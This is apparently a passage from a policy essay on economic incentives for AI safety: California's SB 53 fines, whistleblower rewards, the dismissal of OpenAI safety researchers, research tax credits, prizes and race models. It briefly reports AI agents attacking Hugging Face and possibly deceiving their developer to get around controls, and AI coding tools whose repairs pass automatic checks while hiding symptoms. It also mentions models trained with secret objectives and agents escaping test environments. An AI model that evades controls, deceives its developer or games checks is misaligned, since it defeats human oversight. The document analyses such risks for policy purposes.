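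The Californian penalty gives voluntary pledges some legal force. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argues that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as competition intensifies. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. But fining a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found vague wording in most frameworks, which makes a breach hard to prove.

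SB 53's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the $1 million limit applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. But the limit covers only penalties under SB 53, and victims can still sue for damages under other laws.

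Publicity about a proven breach may add to the penalty, but it does little to deter a developer that expects its customers not to care.

### What one fine did to 200 paper mills

Good evidence that fines improve compliance comes from American pulp and paper mills, whose permits limit the pollution in their waste water. In a 2005 article, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward used monthly discharge reports from more than 200 large mills in the 1990s to relate each mill's violations to recent fines on that mill and on others in the same state. In the year after an additional fine, the rate of violations across the state fell by about two-thirds.

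Almost all of the improvement came from the regulator's reputation, because mills that had not been fined responded nearly as strongly as the mill that had. In terms of Becker's condition, one fine raised every mill's estimate of p. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. In a second study in 2008, Shimshack and Ward found that even mills well within their limits reduced their pollution further after regulators fined others.

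Regulators may fine mills when violations are unusually common, so part of the fall in violations after a fine could be a return to normal. Statistical adjustments reduce that problem but may not remove it. The effect is still large enough to suggest that a first serious fine on one frontier developer would influence the others, since there are few of them and they watch one another closely. But the mills had to measure and report their discharges every month, so regulators usually knew when one had broken its limit. The study provides little evidence about fines for breaches that nobody outside the company can see.

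### Paying people who know

When a developer hides an incident, its own staff are the people most likely to know. Outside investigators usually arrive only after something has visibly gone wrong. California announced its investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, as Xinhua reports, about two months after the Hugging Face attack.

Reports from staff could considerably raise the chance of detection. Suppose 20 employees know about a breach and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 33% (1 − 0.98^20). A reward that raised each person's chance to 5% would raise the combined chance to 64%. For the $8 million breach, the fine needed would fall from about $24 million to $12.5 million, assuming that every report leads to a fine. Colleagues influence one another, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

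The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the best-known reward scheme. Congress created the scheme in 2010. Someone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. Informants can stay anonymous if they report through a lawyer. The largest award, in 2023, was about $279 million.

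Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, before the SEC scheme existed. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 7% for the SEC. A federal statute lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money the government recovers, and it often applies in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were not available.

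Health care differs from other industries in more ways than its rewards, so the gap may overstate the effect of rewards. It also measures who reveals fraud, not how much fraud occurs. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated in 2022 that the SEC scheme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at companies whose staff became able to earn rewards, compared with companies whose staff could already earn them under state laws.

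Rewards matter partly because reporting a breach often damages the employee's career. In 82% of the cases where Dyck, Morse and Zingales could name the employee who reported, that person claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed substantially.

### Protection without payment

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. Illinois has similar rules.

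The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it excludes contractors. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to respond, but not reports to journalists or outside researchers. It offers no payment for reporting.

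Paying whistleblowers under SB 53 would require larger fines as well as a reward clause. The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million. Without the SEC's threshold, a 30% share of that maximum would be $300,000. Suppose an engineer thinks that reporting a breach carries a 50% chance of losing $3 million in pay and shares, and a 25% chance of leading to a penalty. The expected loss is $1.5 million, so the award would have to be $6 million to offset it, and at a 30% share the penalty would have to be $20 million. A 10% share of a $1.5 billion European fine would be $150 million, but the AI Act doesn't offer awards either.

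The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that US Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give people who report the smuggling of advanced AI chips a share of the resulting fines. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced the same year, would protect AI workers who report safety concerns but would not pay them.

Paying a share of the fine also gives no reward to an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule, because there is no fine to share. SB 53 protects such an employee if the danger is specific and substantial. A regulator could offer fixed awards for these reports, funded by a charge on large developers like the one Illinois already uses to fund the agency that administers its law.

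### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety.

The fired researchers replied a week later with a public letter. Korbak had been told the dismissal was over how Korbak communicated with METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems easy to monitor and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of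 its near-term interests. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

More details emerged later that month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI.

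A company that builds dangerous models has good reason to control who learns how its systems work, and disappearing messages make it harder to check who has been told. But OpenAI has not published what the three shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether it enforced a neutral rule, used the rule to remove critics, or did some of both.

The case shows a gap in the law whichever account is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI as saying that Californian law generally protects people who report to the government or within their company, but not those who report to private groups or the press. Bullock adds that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not have legal protection. An SEC-style award would not have helped the three either, because neither METR nor Redwood is a regulator.

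Companies may not act on warnings that staff report internally. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned OpenAI's executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. To address this weakness, a regulator could approve outside evaluators to receive protected reports and require them to keep the reports secret. Staff could then take a warning to someone with the technical knowledge to judge it, and the company could still dismiss anyone who sent its secrets elsewhere.

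### False reports and lost trust

Critics of rewards worry that they attract worthless or dishonest reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than half of them. To deter such reports, the SEC pays only after a successful case and bars people who repeatedly make frivolous claims. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that the stronger rewards in health care led to more frivolous lawsuits. AI safety reports may be harder to sort, because specialists can honestly disagree about whether a strange test result shows danger. A regulator without technical staff would struggle to tell serious warnings from reports motivated by a grudge.

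The more serious objection is that rewards could damage trust inside a laboratory. Safety work depends on people admitting doubts early, often in writing. An engineer may not write down an odd test result if they think a colleague could earn millions by reporting it, and the company may then learn less about its own models. Paying employees a share of the fine also gives them a reason to let a small breach grow into a large one before reporting it.

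The SEC has rules to limit both problems. Employees who report internally first keep their place as the first to report if they go to the SEC within 120 days. Using the company's own channel can increase an award, and unreasonable delay can reduce it. These rules help most where managers act on the reports they receive. The dismissed researchers make the opposite complaint about trust, saying that their removal has discouraged open disagreement about safety. A developer that punishes people for raising doubts will also have fewer written doubts, with or without a reward scheme.

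A small award for reporting may be worse than no award. In a survey experiment published in 2010, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that a low reward could make people less willing to report misconduct that they considered seriously wrong. Similarly, parents in Haifa treated a small fine for lateness as a price. People who work on AI safety often chose the job for moral reasons. If they already earn more than $300,000 a year, an award of up to that amount might persuade few of them to report, and it might make those who would have reported for free look as if they wanted the money.

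## Subsidies, prizes and guaranteed purchases

Fines and whistleblower rewards help enforce existing safety rules, but they do much less to encourage the research that better rules would depend on. A developer that discovers how to tell when a model is deceiving its users pays the full cost, yet every rival can use the result once it is public.

### Research that rivals can copy

Raising damages is a poor way to encourage such research. In the earlier example, a technique costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $30 million in damages. Damages would have to more than triple before a single company could profit from funding the research alone. Developers would then owe far more than the harm they cause, and might hold back useful products.

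The inventor could instead keep the technique secret, which would leave the other four companies' models as dangerous as before. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives the more hopeful example of Volvo, which let its competitors use the three-point seat belt in 1959 and still did well from its reputation for safety. AI developers may find it harder to earn such a reputation, because few customers can tell how a developer trained its model, whereas drivers can see a seat belt.

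Other kinds of research have the same problem. Studies cited in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2022) estimate that an extra dollar of research returns 30% to 50% to society and 7% to 15% to the company that pays.

The imbalance in AI may be larger. According to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), in *Racing to Safety*, laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. That ratio doesn't prove they spend too little, since safety research might be cheaper. Stronger evidence comes from OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling very capable AI. The team received only 1% to 2%, by Arbel's account, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year.

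### Paying for effort or for results

A government can pay researchers while they work, through grants and tax credits, or only if they succeed, through prizes and promises to buy. Economists call these "push" and "pull" funding.

Suppose a safety project costs $6 million and has a 25% chance of success. A grant costs taxpayers $6 million whether or not the project succeeds. A prize has to be at least $24 million to make the project worth attempting, but taxpayers pay it only one time in four, so the average cost is again $6 million. If two teams with the same odds compete, and a coin toss decides the winner if both succeed, each has about a 22% chance of winning, so the prize has to rise to about $27 million.

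| Instrument | Who chooses the project | Who loses money if it fails | What officials have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | Taxpayers | Whether the proposal is promising |
| Tax credit | The company | Taxpayers and the company | Whether the spending counts as safety research |
| Prize | The contestants | The contestants | Whether the result passes the test |
| Promise to buy | The companies | The companies | Whether the product meets the standard, and what to pay |

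Pull funding is useful when researchers know more than the funder about which ideas will work, because only researchers who believe in an idea will risk their own money on it. But a university team may not have $6 million to risk, and the funder has to define success before anyone has achieved it. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, recommend using pull funding to supplement grants, not replace them.

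### Tax credits for safety research

The most detailed American proposal for a safety credit is the *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would give companies a tax credit worth 25% of qualifying spending on eight kinds of research. These include protection against attacks, fail-safe mechanisms, privacy, governance, fairness, how people work with AI, and alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human values.

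A company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish the findings except where security requires redactions, and maintain a public safety policy. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme and could consult technical agencies. The credit would expire after ten years. In March 2025, the group began pressing Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package (Axios, 2025), but Congress passed the package in July without it.

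The requirement to spend more each year could work in two ways. Suppose a developer spends $100 million one year and $104 million the next. If exceeding the first year's total makes all of the second year's spending eligible, the developer receives $26 million for $4 million of extra research. If only the increase is eligible, it receives $1 million. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, writes that the aim is to reward new spending, which suggests the second reading. But under that reading, a company that raised its spending from $100 million to $140 million and kept it there would collect $10 million once, while one that alternated between the two amounts would collect $10 million every second year.

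Haykel's worked example also shrinks the benefit by treating the credit as a tax exemption. A company spends $40 million on qualifying research, and 25% of that, $10 million, becomes exempt from tax. At the American corporate rate of 21%, this saves $2.1 million, about 5% of the research cost. A true credit would cut the tax bill by the full $10 million. Neither helps a company that owes no tax, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, unless the government pays the credit in cash or lets the company sell it. Haykel mentions both options.

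If the $10 million safety measure qualified, even a true 25% credit would only cut the developer's shortfall from $8 million to $5.5 million, so the developer still would not install it. Such a credit changes decisions only for projects that would nearly pay for themselves without it.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader system, with a credit for safety research, tax breaks for customers who buy secure products, and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers. Narotzki, who reviewed their 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, lists the spending that would qualify: training staff in secure design, alignment research, testing against attacks, and work on explaining how models reach their decisions. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories that officials can verify and refine them later. The IRS would check claims using companies' safety documents and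 industry benchmarks, according to a summary of the draft. Narotzki notes that tax officials may lack the expertise and need help from outside specialists.

Taking back a developer's benefits makes an accident more expensive for the developer, but only by the amount of those benefits. A company that has collected $50 million in credits would lose that amount, which is small compared with the $2 billion accident in the earlier example. The draft would therefore add tax surcharges for preventable harm.

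The tax break for customers would be modelled on the American credits for energy-efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products. Arbel suggests, as an illustration, a 10% credit on tokens from certified models. If the developer in the example sold $100 million of tokens a year, its customers would save $10 million. The developer could then raise its prices to keep much of that saving, probably enough to pay for the safety measure. A foreign developer selling to Americans would have the same incentive. However, there is no accepted test for some of the properties Arbel wants to certify, such as resistance to deceptive behaviour, as there is for a refrigerator's electricity use.

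The research credit has a similar weakness. It is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a credit for half the cost of clinical trials of drugs for rare diseases. Congress reduced the credit to a quarter of the cost from 2018. Hundreds of these drugs have reached the market, but a drug regulator decides whether each one works, and no comparable body evaluates AI safety research.

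### What ordinary research credits achieved

A British reform provides strong evidence that research credits can work. In August 2008 the UK doubled the asset limit for its more generous research tax relief from €43 million to €86 million. Companies under the limit could deduct an extra 75% of their research spending from taxable profits, compared with 30% for larger ones. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared companies just below the new limit with similar companies just above it.

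The relief increased patenting by about 76%, though from a low base, since most of these companies had no patents. The effect lasted up to seven years, and companies working on similar technologies also patented more. The relief produced roughly $2 of private research for every $1 it cost taxpayers. Companies did not have to file patents to claim it, so the increase is unlikely to come from patents filed just to qualify.

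The British response was probably large because the companies were small and short of money, and it was strongest among those most likely to have trouble borrowing. Frontier developers, by contrast, have raised tens of billions of dollars. Arbel argues, plausibly, that a safety credit would still influence where a research director assigns the next team of engineers or cluster of chips, but the British result doesn't show this.

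Companies can also claim the money without doing more research. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a scheme that taxed the profits of qualifying high-tech companies at 15% instead of the normal 25%. To qualify, a medium-sized company had to spend at least 4% of its sales on research. One with sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and research spending of 3.5 million could save 1 million yuan in tax by relabelling 500,000 yuan of office costs as research.

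Many companies reported research spending just above the threshold, and their other administrative costs dropped sharply at the same point. Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2% of the reported research spending was other costs relabelled as research, and that the rest was real. They find the scheme could still be worthwhile if other companies learned enough from the research.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, once put losses from error and fraud in tax relief for research at 3.6%. After it began checking claims at random, it raised the estimate for 2020–21 to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, and found something wrong in about half of all claims, according to the accountants' body ICAEW. HMRC says a common error is claiming for spending that was not part of qualifying research. It doubled its compliance staff and required more information from claimants. The accountancy firm Azets reports that the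 estimated loss fell to 6.4% in 2023–24.

### Safety work that also improves the product

Relabelling would be easier in AI because the same work often makes a model both safer and more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can make it less likely to give dangerous advice and more useful to paying customers. Arbel cites studies showing that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability.

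Suppose a developer already spends $400 million a year on making its agents finish long tasks without mistakes, because customers pay for reliability. If it called half of that safety research, a 25% tax credit would give it $50 million without any new research. A rule that spending must rise each year wouldn't prevent this by itself, because the renamed work would look like an increase unless the tax authority recalculated the previous year's spending under the same definition.

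Arbel replies that laboratories already have every reason to invest in capability, so designing elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, especially if exposure would damage their reputation. But a company could claim the subsidy without diverting any of it, by relabelling work it was going to do anyway as safety work, much as Chinese companies relabelled their office costs.

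A credit for this kind of work could even increase the danger. If a new method cuts the chance of an accident per task by 20% but makes agents so much more useful that customers give them twice as many tasks, the expected number of accidents rises by 60%.

Officials could reduce the problem by paying only for work that a company has little commercial reason to do, which might include publishing safety methods that failed or building tests that rivals can use. They could also check claims closely. Chen and colleagues find that when relabelling is common, a scheme limited to fewer companies can produce real research more cheaply than a general credit, because auditors can concentrate on those companies. Frontier developers are few enough for specialists to examine every claim.

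### A promise to buy vaccine

Governments that pay for results don't have to decide which spending qualifies for support. The largest completed test of this approach is an advance market commitment for vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year.

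Vaccine manufacturers had two reasons not to commit to large-scale supply. Poor countries could pay little, and once a company had built a factory, buyers could press it to sell at a price that didn't cover the investment. Five countries and the Gates Foundation therefore pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, before the companies had committed. The scheme opened in 2009 under Gavi, an international organisation that finances vaccines for poor countries.

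A company that joined had to sign a ten-year supply contract and charge no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it received a share of the $1.5 billion, paid as a bonus on its first sales. Expected demand was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year received 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

Linking the money to promised capacity was important. If the donors had offered a bonus on every dose until the fund ran out, a single supplier with a small factory could have slowly collected all of it, and a bigger factory would only have brought the money in sooner.

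GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and increased their commitments as Gavi asked for more. By 2016 Gavi was distributing over 160 million doses a year, in 60 of the 73 eligible countries. By 2018 nearly half of the children in the 73 countries were receiving all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. India, by far the largest of them, had started only in 2017 and only in five states. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 at a reported price of $2 a dose.

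Critics said that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one company would probably have taken less, but argue that offering too little is much worse than offering too much. They calculate that $3.50 was better than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price.

The pneumococcal vaccine saved an estimated 700,000 lives, but Kremer and colleagues do not credit all of them to the commitment, because nobody knows when the companies would have supplied poor countries without it, or at what price. The best available comparison is rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. In Gavi's countries, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. If pneumococcal coverage had risen as slowly as rotavirus coverage, about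 67 million fewer babies would have been immunised.

A comparison with one other vaccine is weak evidence, because the two differed in more than how Gavi paid for them. All three economists also helped to design the scheme. Their stronger, more cautious argument is that the vaccine cost so little for its health benefits, about $83 for each year of healthy life gained, that the commitment was worthwhile if it had even a small chance of speeding up supply.

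The pilot is weak evidence on whether such a promise can produce an invention, because a vaccine for rich countries already existed in 2007 and versions for developing countries were in late trials. The money mainly paid for factories. AI safety has the opposite problem, since copying software costs almost nothing but the most important tools don't exist yet. A promise to buy one would also have to cover its use by every developer. For example, a government might offer $200 million for a program that reliably detects when an AI agent is escaping its test environment, on condition that the inventor lets everyone use it free.

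Kremer and colleagues warn that politics favours easier targets. A company with a nearly finished product lobbies harder than one with an early idea, and politicians gain little from a success that comes after they leave office. A government could offset this by promising to buy several products at once, some nearly ready and some far from ready.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

A prize pays for one demonstration of success instead of continuing sales. The AI Cyber Challenge, which the American military's research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, offered prizes for systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams received $2 million each for reaching the final, according to DARPA (2024). This money made it easier for small teams to continue. The top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

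The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs and left the systems to work alone for about 143 hours. Under DARPA's scoring guide (2025), repairing a flaw earned three times as many points as finding one. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that a last-minute answer earned half as many points as an immediate one, and that teams lost points for inaccurate submissions. All seven finalists agreed to publish their prize-funded systems so that anyone could use them.

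Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems repaired 12. In the 2024 semifinal, systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. The prize doesn't deserve credit for the whole increase since then, because the tasks changed and commercial AI models improved.

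The scores partly measured reliability as well as skill at security. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219, mainly because its system kept running. The second- and third-placed systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Reliability matters to anyone who wants to use such a system, but it makes the ranking a weaker guide to which team had the best methods.

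Zhang and colleagues also had two AI coding tools repair the same flaws outside the competition. Experts reviewed the repairs that passed every automatic check and found that 38% from one tool and 46% from the other were wrong. Some hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of repetitions, while others changed what the program did. Even the more accurate finalists got 16% to 21% of their repairs wrong. A prize that relied only on automatic checks would have paid for many of these wrong repairs.

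### What a safety prize would have to measure

The challenge worked fairly well because the organisers had planted the flaws themselves and so knew the right answers. A safety prize could copy this by training models to have hidden bad habits and asking contestants to find them. Researchers at Anthropic ran a small version in 2025, giving a model a secret objective that three of four teams discovered.

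Such a prize would have to count false alarms as well as successes. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a planted habit. A detector that catches nine of them but also flags nine of the 90 harmless models is wrong in half of its alarms. The organisers would also have to keep the test models secret, or contestants would build detectors that work only on those models. As with the software repairs, experts would have to inspect the winning entries by hand.

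Planted habits may also be easier to find than those that develop by accident during training. A prize can pay for a better detector, but winning it doesn't prove that the detector will catch the next dangerous model. A prize for "the safest AI" would be even harder to judge, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

Arbel also suggests honours without cash, including a presidential medal for safety research. One precedent is a federal programme that lets workplaces with good safety systems fly a special flag. Injury rates at these workplaces are about half the average for their industries, but a workplace generally needs a better-than-average injury record to join, so the comparison shows little about the flag's effect.

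### The government as a customer

A government that buys AI for its own use can attach conditions to its contracts without setting up a prize. In the $10 million example, it could offer a contract only to developers that had installed the safety measure. Any contract that brought the developer more than $8 million in profit would make the measure worth installing. This could cost taxpayers much less than a subsidy, because the government gets a service it wanted anyway. Arbel proposes that companies with strong safety records also get faster security clearances and access to government data.

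Buyers can also use their purchasing power for other purposes. An executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. A supplier that lost a contract for breaking this condition could also have to pay for removing its model.

The clearest case of a buyer pushing against a developer's safeguards came in early 2026. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the American defence department. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using its models in their defence work.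 Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits. Anthropic sued in March, and of the first court rulings, some favoured the company and others the government.

The department made a serious argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. But a military buyer gains from fewer restrictions, while much of the harm from a mistake may fall on other people. Its interests can therefore differ from the public's, just as a developer's can.

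The contract was a small part of the threat. Anthropic's sales were then about $14 billion a year, so even the full $200 million paid in one year would have been less than 2% of revenue. The label could cost far more, because many large companies also work for the military and might drop a labeled supplier to protect their own contracts. A government that wanted stricter safeguards could use the same pressure. Congress could make those safeguards harder for new leaders to reverse by writing them into procurement law and requiring the department to explain any exception publicly.

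## Competition between developers and between countries

The developer in the $10 million example had no rival and only compared the cost of a safety measure with the losses it would prevent. When a rival is close behind, a developer that takes time to be careful may also lose the reward for being first, which can be far larger than the cost of any safety measure or fine.

### The penalty that stops a race

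Suppose two developers are racing to release a new kind of model, and the winner will earn $1 billion. Each can test its model carefully or hurry. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if only one hurries, it has a 90% chance. Each developer that hurries also adds a 10% chance of an accident that would cost each developer $1 billion. The table gives the developers' expected profits in millions of dollars.

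| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 500, B 500 | A 0, B 800 |
| A hurries | A 800, B 0 | A 300, B 300 |

Whatever B does, A earns $300 million more by hurrying than by being careful, and the same is true of B. So both hurry and expect $300 million each, although they would expect $500 million each if both were careful.

In this race, a $50 million penalty for hurrying doesn't change either developer's choice and leaves each $50 million poorer. Both choose to be careful only when the penalty exceeds $300 million, or $600 million if the authorities catch half of all breaches. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is far too small to change their choices. The largest European fine for a developer with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, which would be enough if the chance of paying it were above 20%.

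A reward for being careful also has to exceed $300 million per developer. It costs much more than a penalty because no developer has to pay a penalty that successfully deters carelessness, while the government would have to reward both careful developers, at a total cost of more than $600 million.

A larger prize also requires a larger penalty. If winning were worth $4 billion, hurrying would add $1.6 billion to a developer's expected winnings and $100 million to its expected losses, so the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion. If winning were worth less than $250 million, both developers would be careful without any penalty. A tax that took more than three-quarters of the original prize would also make them careful, though it might discourage companies from developing the model at all.

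### What restraint achieves when rivals respond

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race between three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the danger of a catastrophe. The race runs from the automation of machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profit would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If arriving early mattered half as much to winning the prize, the race would take about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

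If one laboratory alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by 27% as much as it would under the rule. Gan also finds that the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on audits and controls, would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from speed as before.

The 75% figure is an assumption. The common rule would nearly halt capability research, with only 0.06% of computing power going into it. A rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 47%. The model also leaves out what customers lose by waiting.

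Companies that can watch one another may sometimes slow down without a government requiring it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Getting ahead of safety research risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 6% if both keep pace with safety research. Both would then prefer the slower pace if the yearly chance of disaster from racing were more than about 4%.

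Companies that prefer a slower pace can sustain it only if each resists sprinting ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies race when the risk is low, may race or hold back when it is moderate, and hold back when it is high. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that hides its newest model can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Companies also consider only their own lost profits, so they may keep racing when the public would consider the risk unacceptable.

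### Punishing the reckless or helping the careful

Developers can also penalise or reward one another. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race over many rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances at a higher speed, s. The developers share a small income from sales in each round, and the first to finish takes a large prize, which they split if they finish together. If the winner was unsafe, there is a chance, p, that a disaster destroys everything it has earned. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

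Suppose cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, so s is 1.5. Two unsafe developers then finish in two-thirds of the time two safe ones take, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round unless a disaster happens. If p is the probability of a disaster, developers as a group do better by cutting corners when 1.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, which means p is below one-third.

When the risk from cutting corners (p) is between 33% and 78%, developers would do better as a group by taking precautions, but individually they drift towards going without them because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival. Two developers of the same type each get half. A safe developer's shares against the two types of rival therefore add up to 0.5, and an unsafe developer's add up to 1.5. Unsafe developers also win 1.5 times as fast, so safe development spreads only if 0.5 is greater than 1.5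 × 1.5 × (1 − p), which requires p to be above 78%.

Incentives are useful in that middle range. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, and can speed up a safe rival by sharing staff or knowledge. Either response also slows the developer that makes it.

Punishment usually works at least as well as reward in this range. It can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the target, because it can keep the unsafe developer from winning. A reward helps only if it speeds up the recipient by more than it slows the giver. If it adds 1.5 to the recipient's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's, developers that give rewards gain ground on unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 56%, rather than 78%. But developers that accept rewards and give none do even better, so few keep giving them. Rewards work better than punishment only when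 they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient by much more.

When the risk p is below 33%, a strong punishment that takes little from the punisher pushes developers into precautions that the group would be better off without. Rewards leave the outcome unchanged. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown, and that penalties may work better when it is clearly high.

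That advice rests on a narrow view of what society wants, because a disaster in the model harms only the developer that caused it. In the $10 million example, outsiders lose nine times as much as the developer. With the same ratio here, society would want precautions at any risk above about 3%, rather than 33%, so over-regulation would be far less common. A government also doesn't fall behind in the race when it pays for inspectors or grants, so the costs in the model apply better to rivals policing one another than to public policy.

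An experiment suggests that the developers who most need watching are those who have fallen behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing an idealised AI race responded to their opponent's earlier choices and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. Company directors may behave differently, but if they don't, fines based on revenue will often be smallest for the developers with the most reason to cut corners.

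### Rival customers and their supplier

Competition among the businesses that buy a language model can make them more careful. In Tsoy's economic model, the supplier first decides how much safety training to give its language model, then negotiates a fee with each travel agency separately. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for travellers. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes customers from the others. The agency gains more than the industry as a whole because its rivals lose those customers.

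Suppose there are four agencies, and their services are about halfway between unrelated and identical. Tsoy's formulas then imply that a cut in one agency's costs is worth twice as much to that agency as to the whole industry. If doubling the safety training halves the cost of accidents, each agency aims for about 41% more training than would maximise industry profit. This is still slightly too little for society as a whole, because customers also benefit from cheaper services. It becomes too much only with eight or more agencies. Even this calculation leaves out the direct harm accidents do to customers.

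The supplier, by contrast, may spend too little on training. If extra training costs $3 million and saves each of the four agencies $1 million, it is worth doing. But if the supplier can recover only half of the savings through its fees, it receives $2 million and doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by paying for it together, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy finds that flat subscriptions give the supplier more incentive to invest than per-token fees do.

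| Policy | Effect on safety spending | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Safety audit of the supplier's model | The supplier spends more if the standard is above its current level | A strict standard may drive the supplier out |
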